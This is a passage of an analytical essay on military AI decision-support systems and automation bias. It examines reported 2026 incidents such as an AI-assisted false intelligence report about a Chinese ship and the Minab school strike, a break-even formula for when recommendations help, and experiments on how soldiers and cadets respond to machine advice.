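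### The report about a Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) described a more recent near miss in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on 18 September 2026. That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces made plans to intercept the ship.

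Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) relays more of CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely, found that AI had helped produce it, and called off the operation.

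This account comes from four anonymous sources, only some of whom confirmed the boarding party and the aircraft. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon declined to comment. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. One source said that the report "almost started a war", which is that person's judgement about how China would have reacted.

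The incident may be a textbook case of automation bias, as Keating calls it, but he also notes that nobody has explained exactly how the analyst used the chatbot or how the error came to light. The analyst may have ignored contrary evidence, or may have had none and failed to look for it. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI. In her view, AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from.

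In CNN's account, the chatbot described a cargo and people decided what to do about it. A rule against machine recommendations would not have stopped this error, because the chatbot supplied information, not a recommendation. Turning its answer into a standard report probably made matters worse, since readers higher up had no obvious sign that they should check it differently. A label saying that AI had produced the key finding would have taken little effort and might have prompted the check much earlier. Common practice across government would help too, but The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports that, according to several officials who spoke to CNN, different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards.

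### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to two American cruise missiles and reported 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are higher, including at least 175 in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

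American responsibility for the strike on the school is well supported. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a New York Times report that the US military's own investigation had reached the same preliminary conclusion. The use of AI in the wider campaign is also well supported. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior American officials said they had used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. This evidence does not show that Maven proposed the school as a target.

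The claim that it did comes from Bloomberg, whose sources were people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes's summary of their account, military records still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, an Iranian military force, and Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff reportedly placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations. If this is accurate, it is a clear case of over-reliance with terrible consequences.

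Other reports gave different explanations for the strike. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, who blamed people and outdated information. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other software were to blame. It also reported that Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, an analyst had identified the school in a 2019 note, but the note went unseen because two systems were not connected. The military also had an optional process for vetting targets, but it is unclear whether anyone used it for this target.

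In July, three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Pentagon's target-development platform had such alerts built in. This account complicates the charge of over-reliance because, if it is right, staff relied too little on a machine's warning, and a ban on recommendations would not have made them heed it.

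All these accounts could be partly true. An old label could have passed from the records into Maven's list, and staff could have approved the list while dismissing a warning about the label's age. Bloomberg's report gives some reason to think the recommendations made things worse. Work on target lists that took hours in earlier conflicts took minutes with Maven, and a person who spends hours on a list has a better chance of looking at a recent photograph of each building. Specialists in preventing civilian harm also did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts.

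The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, and Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the attack. But a person can still rely too much on the software by approving a target simply because it was recommended. Members of Congress asked a more useful question, reported by Military Times: "did a human verify the accuracy of this target?"

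The public still had no official answer in late October. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit, but that there was still no final accounting more than 120 days later. Bloomberg's sources said Pentagon officials later planned to withhold the findings until after the November elections. Keating reports that Palantir has changed Maven so that it rechecks the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation, which is a sensible fix for stale data whatever the inquiry concludes about who should have caught the error.

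Human Rights Watch said the attack "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake", because the military had a duty to take all feasible precautions. Such a duty is hard to enforce when each office can blame another. According to Military Times's sources, the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied the outdated intelligence and Central Command used it to create the coordinates.

### How long operators spent on Lavender's names

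In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner Local Call that Israeli officers had treated the outputs of a system called Lavender almost as orders. The system marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike and handled dozens a day. According to the report, officers mainly checked that the person was a man, even though they knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

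The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it used no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the conditions in international law and the military's own rules.

The two accounts may differ partly because the military described what its rules required, while Abraham's sources described what they did under pressure in the first weeks of the war. The sources were anonymous, and their experience may not have been typical. But a rule requiring an independent examination does not show that one took place. Neither account included records of when each name appeared on an officer's screen, what the officer opened and how often he rejected a name, which would settle most of the dispute.

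A twenty-second check would not prove over-reliance if another analyst had already reviewed the name carefully. The reported content of the check is more troubling than its length. If 10 names in 100 were wrong and the officer confirmed only that each belonged to a man, he would approve every wrong name that belonged to a man, however long he took. The f in the opening formula would then be close to zero, so his review would add almost no protection against a faulty recommendation.

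### When the recommendations are accurate

The Israeli legal scholars Yahli Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany warn that even accurate recommendations, carefully used, can increase lawful destruction, because they give an army more targets it is allowed to attack.

The law prohibits an attack if the civilian harm that a commander expects is excessive compared with the military advantage. This test largely applies to one attack at a time, and the law sets no limit on the total harm. If a commander expects each attack to kill one civilian, and the targets are important enough to make that lawful, going from 20 attacks to 2,000 would raise the deaths from about 20 to about 2,000. A shortage of targets once kept the total down. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new system had produced 100 in a day,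 half of which the military attacked.

Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added large language models and 5,000 afterwards, Bloomberg's Katrina Manson has said, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). These figures count targets processed rather than struck, so they don't show that Maven caused five times as many attacks.

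A longer list could also reduce harm if commanders used it to pick targets away from civilians, or if faster strikes ended the war sooner. That depends on what commanders want and how many weapons they have. The argument for holding recommendations back is persuasive where targets are scarce and bombs are plentiful, but it applies to more than recommendations. A display that accurately marked 2,000 lawful targets would create much the same temptation, so a limit on total expected harm would address the problem more directly.

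Better calibration would not solve this problem either. An officer who accepted every sound recommendation and rejected every faulty one could still help destroy far more of a city than an officer with no software would.

### People also choose the wrong building

Supporters of recommendations reply that people make the same mistakes without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to target a Yugoslav supply agency but used a faulty method to locate it, and the databases used to check for such errors did not show that the embassy had moved. In August 2021, a drone crew and analysts followed a white car around Kabul for about eight hours, convinced that its driver was planning an attack. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. In both cases, people had far more time to decide than the Tornado's attackers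 did.

These cases are strong evidence that human targeting is not safe. They provide little evidence of how often each method fails, because nobody has published error rates for human and AI-supported targeting on comparable targets. Experiments with soldiers and cadets can measure how people respond to faulty advice, but not how often wartime target lists contain faulty recommendations.

Those who favour restraint can reply that software increases the number of strikes as well as changing their accuracy. Suppose a staff working without software strikes 25 targets a day and gets one wrong, while with software it strikes 100 and gets three wrong. The error rate falls from 4 percent to 3, but the number of mistakes triples. Whether the 73 extra correct strikes justify the two extra mistakes depends on what those strikes achieve, which accuracy figures don't measure.

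Holding back recommendations would also not correct bad data. If Maven had shown the Minab site without recommending it as a target, staff could still have seen the false label. The restriction would have saved the school only if they had used the extra time to question that label. Having more time did not prevent the strike on the embassy in Belgrade.

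## The case for deciding task by task

Other people would decide task by task whether a system may make recommendations, rather than permit or ban them generally. They would allow recommendations on a task if the system is reliable enough at it, and would require greater reliability when its output is harder to check or its mistakes would do more harm. A headquarters that followed this approach might let software propose convoy routes, but only let it display information about a building that someone wants to bomb.

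The idea has long had support in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Psychologists such as Christopher Wickens and Linda Onnasch treat the amount of automation as a design choice that depends partly on what people must do when it fails. In military policy, its best-known advocates are at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) recommend that commanders ask how clearly a system's purpose is defined, whether its training data support its conclusions, and how well the operator and the machine perform together. They are comfortable with a tool that uses geometry to work out what a sniper can see from a given spot, but wary of one that predicts uprisings, because there are few past cases to learn from and people's intentions are hard to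 observe.

Probasco and colleagues want commanders to set criteria for use based on context and risk, much as they already adjust rules of engagement, and to end a deployment when conditions change. They also want each unit to have an officer who records the system's flaws and its users' mistakes. A later CSET brief, *AI for Military Decision-Making*, keeps that proposal. Without such records, nobody can estimate the numbers the approach depends on.

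### The break-even rule

The opening formula for the chance of a good plan with the software, r × s + (1 − r) × f, is the same as f + r × (s − f). The software helps when this exceeds h, the chance with no recommendation, so r × (s − f) has to be greater than h − f. Dividing by s − f, which is positive as long as good advice leads to better plans than faulty advice, gives

r > (h − f) / (s − f)

The software can do harm only because people do worse after faulty advice than they do alone. If they did equally well in both cases, f would equal h and any system that was sometimes right would help.

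The two tasks below are hypothetical. The simple one could be routing supply trucks through a familiar district, and the complex one could be planning an air operation with dozens of interacting constraints.

| | Simple task | Complex task |
|---|---|---|
| Good plans with no recommendation (h) | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Good plans after a good recommendation (s) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Good plans after a faulty recommendation (f) | 0.55 | 0.25 |
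| Share of recommendations that are good (r) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Good plans with the software | **0.87** | **0.67** |
| Expected loss with no recommendation | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Expected loss with the software, if mistakes after faulty advice cost double | **0.22** | **0.63** |

On accuracy alone, the software is the better choice for both tasks. The threshold happens to be the same for each, since (0.75 − 0.55) / (0.95 − 0.55) and (0.60 − 0.25) / (0.95 − 0.25) both equal 0.5, and both systems exceed it.

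Raising the stakes does not change this result if it makes every bad plan worse by the same factor. If each bad plan caused ten times the losses, total losses would rise tenfold with or without the software, and they would still be lower with it. High stakes are a good reason to demand better evidence about r and f, but they don't by themselves count against a recommendation that reduces mistakes.

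The result can change if mistakes after faulty advice cost more than the mistakes people make alone. They might, because one software flaw can mislead many headquarters at once, and because an enemy who understands the software can steer it towards the worst errors. The reverse is also possible, for instance if the software's typical fault only wastes fuel. Let an ordinary bad plan cost 1 and a bad plan after faulty advice cost k. The expected loss with the software is then

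r × (1 − s) + k × (1 − r) × (1 − f)

and the software is worth having when this is less than 1 − h. With k at 2, the simple task gives 0.04 + 0.18 = 0.22, which still beats 0.25. The complex task gives 0.03 + 0.60 = 0.63, far worse than 0.40. Doubling the cost raises the reliability needed from 0.5 to about 0.76 on both tasks, and only the simple task's software is that good. The simple task can tolerate a k of up to about 2.3, the complex one only about 1.2.

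Suppose a second planner reviews every software proposal for the complex task, which raises f from 0.25 to 0.55 and leaves s unchanged. The expected loss drops to 0.39, just under the 0.40 for people working without the software, so the review would be worthwhile only if it took almost no extra time or effort. A fair comparison would also give the unaided staff a second planner, which would probably raise h.

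Both examples may overestimate how well people use the software, because in each, people with the software do better than either would alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results, in which combinations of people and AI on average did not beat the better of the two. The paper attributes this partly to too little attention to how people learn to use the advice. Buschmeyer, Zenner and Hatfield (2024) reviewed 44 articles on experts using AI advice and concluded that a team beats both its members only when both perform at similar, high levels. A team that does worse than the software can still pass the break-even rule, which compares it only with people working alone. But the pooled results are a reason not to assume that people will keep nearly all the good advice and also correct much of the bad.

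### How reliable is reliable enough?

The rule implies that no single reliability figure suits every task, but researchers have still looked for a typical one. In 2007 Wickens and Stephen Dixon gathered 35 comparisons, from 16 studies, between people who used imperfect automation and people who had none. They scored each comparison by whether the automation made a statistically significant difference and in which direction, then fitted a line relating the scores to reliability. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77. Below about 70 percent reliability, the automation was more likely to hurt performance than to help it.

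This figure is less certain than the interval suggests. In *Separation Management*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) redid the analysis with 34 comparisons from 12 studies, measuring the size of each effect instead of whether it was significant. They got a similar crossing point, 0.65, but the interval ran from 0.39 to 0.72. Only two of the 12 studies had found that automation made people worse at anything, and both came from one research group using very similar tasks. Without those two studies, they could not have calculated a crossing point.

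Many of the experiments also involved spotting things such as an item in baggage or two aircraft on course to come too close, so the figures may not apply to choosing a route. Both analyses included only experiments in which people could see all the raw data and knew that the automation could be wrong. A staff officer who sees a proposed target without the intelligence behind it may need a more reliable system than the participants did.

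The figure for reliability also depends on what the tester counts. Rein and colleagues examined software that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts. When they counted the many pairs of aircraft that it correctly did not flag, its reliability rose above the top of their interval, but when they left those pairs out, it fell below the bottom. The same is true of the Patriot illustration from the 2003 war, in which nearly a third of the alarms were false. If every friendly flight that it did not flag were counted, that software would be right 99.99 percent of the time, but an officer deciding whether to fire needs to know how often the alarms are right.

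An unreliable aid does harm mainly when people keep relying on it. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, people may continue to depend on a diagnostic aid even after its reliability falls below about 0.75 and they would do better without it.

### Software that informs and software that chooses

Automation can gather information, analyse it, select an action or carry the action out. Researchers say a system has a higher degree of automation when it takes on later stages of this work or does more within a stage. Wickens and others have proposed a "lumberjack effect", in which a higher degree of automation helps more when it works and hurts more when it fails. The name comes from the saying that taller trees fall harder.

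Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, base their argument on a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which several of them had published in 2014. Higher degrees of automation were associated with better performance and lower workload while the automation worked, but also with less awareness of the situation and with worse performance when the automation failed. Across the experiments, the average rank correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.34, where −1 would mean that performance fell with every increase in automation.

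The 2014 analysis also looked separately at six experiments that compared software that informs with software that selects an action, and found a correlation of −0.90. This is weaker evidence for drawing the line at recommendations than it appears, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same circle of researchers, two of whom co-wrote the meta-analysis. In a breakdown, the automation stopped and people had to do the job unaided. A planner with a faulty recommendation has a plausible wrong answer instead, which may be easier or harder to deal with than no answer, so the correlation is only indirect evidence about f.

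Later experiments support parts of the pattern. In *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2022), people tracked and classified vessels from a simulated submarine. One group had no automation, another received recommended actions, and a third had software that carried out the actions itself. Recommendations improved performance on the automated task and lowered workload, but people did worse at their other tasks. Late in the session, the software began to misclassify vessels. People whose software acted for them were less likely to notice than those who received recommendations, and just after the failure they classified vessels less accurately than people with no automation.

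Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, gave 204 students a simulated air traffic control task. The software highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude for half of the students and resolved conflicts by itself for the other half. Both versions missed six of 30 conflicts, and the students with highlighting dealt with the missed conflicts faster. Both experiments suggest that people recover less well when software acts for them. Neither compared recommendations with a display that only informs, which is the choice armed forces face with most decision support systems.

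That choice also changes the break-even calculation, because staff who get no recommendations would normally still have a display. If a good display raised h on the invented complex task from 0.60 to 0.70, accuracy would be higher than the recommender's 0.67, even before counting the consequences of mistakes.

The strongest challenge to the lumberjack effect comes from nuclear power. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed crews in a full simulator of a power plant. With more automation the crews became more aware of the situation, and the experiment found no penalty when something failed. Wickens and colleagues replied that the failure was in a plant valve. The automation, software that guided crews through procedures, never made a mistake and might well have helped them cope. They added that eight crews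 in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference, and that the crews' own ratings fitted the lumberjack effect. But they accepted that their meta-analysis had lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and called its application to such work an open issue.

The two sides partly disagree about what counts as a failure. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that overly narrow definitions of failure limit what models of human performance can explain, and uses three aviation safety events to challenge one such definition. A broad definition seems right for military planning, because software can work as its makers intended and still recommend the wrong target if a database entry is outdated.

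Jamieson and Skraaning also raise a more basic question, whether data can predict performance in reasonably complex systems at all. If they are right to doubt it, a low-risk trial on a simple route is little guide to performance in a complex air operation, and each complex task needs its own evidence.

There is also a gap in the evidence on newer AI. Macnamara (2026) points out that early research on automation bias used systems that followed fixed rules and always gave the same output for the same input. She thinks people may be especially prone to favour information from AI. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) leaves open whether the lumberjack effect persists, grows or changes with generative AI, which can do all four stages of the work at once.

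### Reliability in a new war

An army can measure r on exercises, but the figure may not hold when a war starts. Probasco and colleagues warn that AI systems tend to fail in settings unlike those of their training. For example, a model that learned to find flooded buildings in images of Houston might not work on images of Germany. Enemies also hide their rarest and most valuable equipment, so the software has few examples to learn from. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that few models of battle, apart from those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated. The AI Now Institute's *Safety and War* argues that developers use narrow tests to support claims that the tests cannot substantiate. Leaders who turn to AI to reduce uncertainty also become uncertain about whether the AI will fail, according to another CSET report.

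A small error in the estimate of r can reverse the decision. If the simple task's software were right 70 percent of the time instead of 80, the chance of a good plan would fall from 0.87 to 0.83, still well above the unaided 0.75. But with double costs, the expected loss would rise to about 0.31, and the staff would do better without the recommendation.

An average can also hide poor performance in some conditions. Suppose software that pairs weapons with targets is right 95 percent of the time in clear weather and 50 percent in cloud, and that two days in three are clear. Its overall r is 0.80. With the simple task's other numbers and double costs, the threshold is 0.76, so the software would be well above it in clear weather and well below it in cloud. A single permission for "weapon pairing" would therefore be too broad. Narrower permissions would fix that, but each would rest on fewer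 test cases.

Some products have no natural limit on the tasks they cover. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes systems that use general-purpose AI to generate recommendations across the chain of command. Probasco and colleagues object to demonstrations of an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, proposes courses of action and sends commands to drones. A commander could still permit such a system task by task, but only if its makers had tested it separately on each task and its users kept to the permitted tasks.

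Probasco and colleagues' main safeguard is to keep every deployment reversible. This works for convoy routes, where faults soon become apparent, but it is much weaker for strikes, because a commander who never learns of a mistake has no reason to reverse the deployment.

### The same software with different users

The value of f depends on the people and their circumstances as much as on the software. In the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, students resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when they reported more fatigue or a higher workload than usual, and more when they trusted the automation more than usual. An earlier experiment by the same team had linked rising trust to slower recovery, so trust is not yet a reliable guide to f. The US Air Force's research laboratory has also looked for lasting individual traits that should affect aptitude requirements for jobs with autonomous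 systems (AFRL, 2020).

Suppose fatigue lowers f on the simple task from 0.55 to 0.35. With double costs, the expected loss with the software rises from 0.22 to 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 for rested staff working unaided. But fatigue also makes people plan worse on their own. If their h falls to 0.65, their unaided loss is 0.35, and using the software is again the better choice. Measuring h with rested officers and f with exhausted ones would therefore lead to the wrong decision.

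Orders can change f faster than fatigue can. Probasco and colleagues cite reports that the Israeli military used its Gospel and Lavender systems with extensive oversight before October 2023 and then relaxed it. "We didn't go through them one by one," one source said. If those reports are accurate, evidence that reviewers caught faulty recommendations before that date could not justify how the military used the same systems afterwards.

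## Do military users follow machine advice too much or too little?

A few researchers have tested how cadets, soldiers and other military personnel respond to machine advice. In an experiment, researchers can plant faulty recommendations and count how often people accept them, which is rarely possible with a wartime target list. In most of these experiments, participants stuck to their own judgement more than critics of AI targeting would expect. But the experiments measured different things, and the finding that cadets rejected good machine advice in 44 percent of trials means much less than it seems to.

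### Friend or enemy aircraft

The largest experiment tested civilians. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and used a short list of identifying features to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They did five untimed practice rounds with immediate feedback, then ten real rounds with seven or ten seconds for each. The last five real rounds were harder, with one of the features completely hidden in the picture.

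After each answer, a "team member" gave a recommendation, and the participant could keep the first answer or change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its recommendation was right. Participants received no advice in one round out of nine, and their first answer stood.

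Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. This rate was less than two percentage points higher when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, and about three and a half points higher in the harder rounds. People who had done well during practice changed their answers a little less often. A human analyst persuaded more people than an algorithm when both were described as well tested, but fewer when both were described as still in testing.

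Horowitz and Kahn mainly studied how knowledge of AI affects reliance. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm's advice, people with a little experience followed it more, and the effect levelled off among the most experienced. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. The survey is less informative about real experts, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants got full marks on two quiz questions about AI. Half of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake.

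A later experiment suggests that military personnel might do this task differently from the public, though Horowitz and Kahn had seen no reason to think so. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets, just under half of those invited, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had been to university and were 25 or younger.

In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the AI's advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. These rates are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, 516 for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, but the advice was wrong in only about half of them. Counting only the rounds with wrong advice would roughly double the rates, to about 7.8 and 18.0 percent. The paper's statistical model of those rounds, which adjusts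 for age, sex and other differences, gives similar predicted rates of 8.3 and 18.2 percent.

The second pair of figures better measures how often wrong advice changed someone's mind. The 95 percent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public, so the difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

It is less clear whether military education explains the difference. Kahn and colleagues think that West Point's training, including its teaching on AI, probably helped, though they say they cannot prove it. There is little support for this in their own model, where neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who followed wrong advice. The two groups also differed in other ways. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were far more common. The cadets came from one country and earned a small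 course bonus for taking part.

A bigger worry is that the public got only 52 percent of the practice pictures right, when guessing between the two possible answers would get about 50 percent. The cadets got 77 percent. Many of the public either could not do the task or were not trying. Someone who is guessing has no reason to defend a first answer and might sensibly defer to anyone who sounds more confident. The model adjusts for practice scores, but five pictures are a crude measure of ability.

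The cadets also switched more often for an adviser described as well tested, in 8.5 percent of rounds compared with 4.6 percent for one described as still in testing. The matched public hardly distinguished between the two. The paper's summary tables put overall switching at about twice the level implied by these figures, so the difference between advisers is more reliable than the rates themselves. Kahn and colleagues take this difference as a sign that cadets are better calibrated. But the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other, because the researchers decided at random whether each recommendation was right. The cadets were responding to the description, which is reasonable when it is true. An officer who responded the same way to a supplier's exaggerated claims would rely on the software too much.

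### What the 44 percent counts

Kahn and colleagues report "algorithm aversion", which they define as rejecting correct advice, in 44.4 percent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 percent of the public's. The cadets rejected correct advice in 229 trials and followed wrong advice in only 20. Read literally, the cadets' under-reliance was about 11 times as common as their over-reliance.

The 229 counted as not following the advice almost certainly include cadets who agreed with it from the start. The researchers counted participants as following advice only if they switched their answers to match it. A cadet who correctly answered "enemy", received the same answer from the algorithm and kept his own would therefore count as not following.

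The arithmetic supports this reading. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, or 1,180 in total, and should have received AI advice in four-ninths of them, about 524. The paper's total is 516, so it must cover nearly all the rounds with AI advice, not just those in which the cadet and the algorithm disagreed. The advice was right in about half of these, or 258. If cadets had really rejected it in 229 of those 258, they would have been wrong 89 percent of the time after correct advice, although they had scored 77 percent during practice with no advice.

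A rough correction is possible. If the cadets' first answers were right 77 percent of the time, as in practice, the rounds divide as follows:

| Cadets' easier rounds with AI advice (estimates) | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First answer already matched the advice | 199 | 59 |
| Disagreed, then switched to the advice | 29 | 20 |
| Disagreed, and kept the first answer | 30 | 179 |
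| Total | 258 | 258 |

On these estimates, cadets wrongly rejected good advice about 30 times and wrongly accepted bad advice 20 times, a ratio of three to two instead of 11 to one. A weaker version of the paper's conclusion still holds. The cadets rejected about half of the corrections they needed, but accepted the algorithm's advice in only about a tenth of the cases where it contradicted a right answer. These figures are uncertain because they depend on how many recommendations happened to be right. If the number had been 247 instead of 258, the estimate of helpful switches would fall from 29 to 18.

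Even the 30 rejections may have little to do with algorithms. The cadets changed their answers about as often on the advice of a human analyst (6.1 percent) as on the advice of an AI (6.5 percent), so they seem to have been reluctant to change their minds whatever the source. Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from the cadets' confidence in their first answers.

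The same counts give a rough break-even point. When everyone answers first, advice can help only by changing a wrong answer to a right one, and can do harm only by changing a right answer to a wrong one. The chance of a right final answer after good advice, s, is therefore h + 29/258, and the chance after faulty advice, f, is h − 20/258. Putting these into the break-even rule gives

(h − f) / (s − f) = 20 / (20 + 29) ≈ 0.41

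An algorithm that was right more than about 40 percent of the time would have improved the cadets' accuracy. This threshold is low because the cadets were fairly good at choosing when to follow the advice. The public switched to wrong advice 143 times and to right advice about 78 times, so an algorithm would have had to be right more than about 65 percent of the time to improve their accuracy. One that was right 60 percent of the time would have made the cadets more accurate and the public less accurate.

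### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (Shereshevsky, Shandler and Gross, *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026) comes much closer to the decisions that critics worry about than the aircraft experiments, in which nobody had to approve an attack. According to the abstract, which the security researcher Schneier reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a detailed replica of a real military targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the project as an experimental survey in which participants assess intelligence on a target from either an AI or human analysts.

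*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision support system. The gap was widest when the strike was likely to cause heavy collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations, and he does not say how large the gap was.

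This is good evidence against the idea that military personnel automatically defer to a machine because it is a machine. It is weaker evidence that they rely on machines too little, because the comparison is between two advisers, not between sound and faulty strikes. Suppose officers approve 95 of 100 strikes when human analysts propose them, but only 85 of the same strikes when software does. This would count as algorithm aversion. But if 30 of the 100 targets were wrong, the officers would have approved at least 25 wrong targets from the analysts and at least 15 from the software. They would be relying too much on both, and their extra suspicion of the software could have saved lives.

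The gap does show some inconsistency. If two proposed strikes rest on equally good intelligence and would do the same harm, who proposed them should not matter. The participants may have been too suspicious of the software or too trusting of the analysts. The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

The researchers also tested the effect of explaining the system's advice. Shereshevsky reports that giving participants more detailed information eliminated the gap between human and machine advice. According to the abstract, explanation features also reduced aversion and encouraged participants to evaluate the algorithm's recommendations more thoughtfully. This result fits the view that officers reject good advice only because they cannot see where it came from.

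Closing the gap does not show that the officers made better decisions. It can close because people approve more of the machine's strikes or fewer of the analysts', with very different consequences for the people in the buildings. More information can also make a bad recommendation more convincing. For example, two old reports that place a commander at an address look reassuring even if he moved out last month. To show that explanation improves judgement, the researchers would have to explain some faulty recommendations too and count how many participants still approved them.

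The participants may also have been more careful than they would be at work. Israeli personnel taking part in a study of AI targeting probably knew that the subject was controversial and that a quick approval would look bad. They had no queue of names waiting behind each decision. The finding is therefore compatible with the disputed reports that officers approved Lavender's names in seconds.

### Labels on a gunner's screen

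Australian researchers tested software that gives information without recommending anything. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed video clips to 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each trainee played a gunner in a shelter 500 metres from the colleagues they were protecting, and used a mouse to aim and fire. Their orders were to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent.

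Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached or walked past the colleagues. In one series the stranger carried a rifle or a camera, and in the other a gun or a phone. Some clips had no labels. Others had boxes and captions imitating object-recognition software, and the captions could be right or wrong. The researchers modelled what affected the chance of a correct decision.

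The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether right or wrong. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted their own eyes. They also note that they had warned participants that the labels could be inaccurate, which may have led some to ignore the labels entirely.

The trainees could not always rely on their own eyes, however. In the rifle-and-camera series, their accuracy depended heavily on what the stranger carried. If the researchers used an ordinary logit model, their estimates imply that even in the clearer footage, trainees made the right decision about 93 percent of the time when he had a rifle but only about 29 percent when he had a camera, meaning they usually shot the man with the camera. An accurate "camera" label could have prevented many of those mistakes but apparently did not. This looks like harmful under-reliance, although the warning gave the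 trainees some reason for it. In the gun-and-phone series, they were right about 95 percent of the time in the clearer footage, so the labels could not have improved their accuracy much.

The experiment also had only 81 participants, so finding no significant effect doesn't rule out a moderate one. In the clearer rifle-and-camera clips, the estimated effect of accurate labels was zero, but the margin of error included shifts of about ten percentage points in either direction for a fifty-fifty decision. In the less clear version of those clips, trainees did best with wrong labels and worst with none. That pattern is hard to explain except as noise, which suggests that the experiment was too small to detect a subtle effect.

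### When a person and a machine recommend different routes

In each of those experiments, participants had one adviser at a time. In practice, staff often hear from a person and a machine at once, and the two can disagree. Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn's *In Automation We Trust?* gives the example of two aircraft that collided in 2002. The automatic warning systems told one pilot to descend and the other to climb. The first pilot obeyed, but the second also descended because an air traffic controller had told him to.

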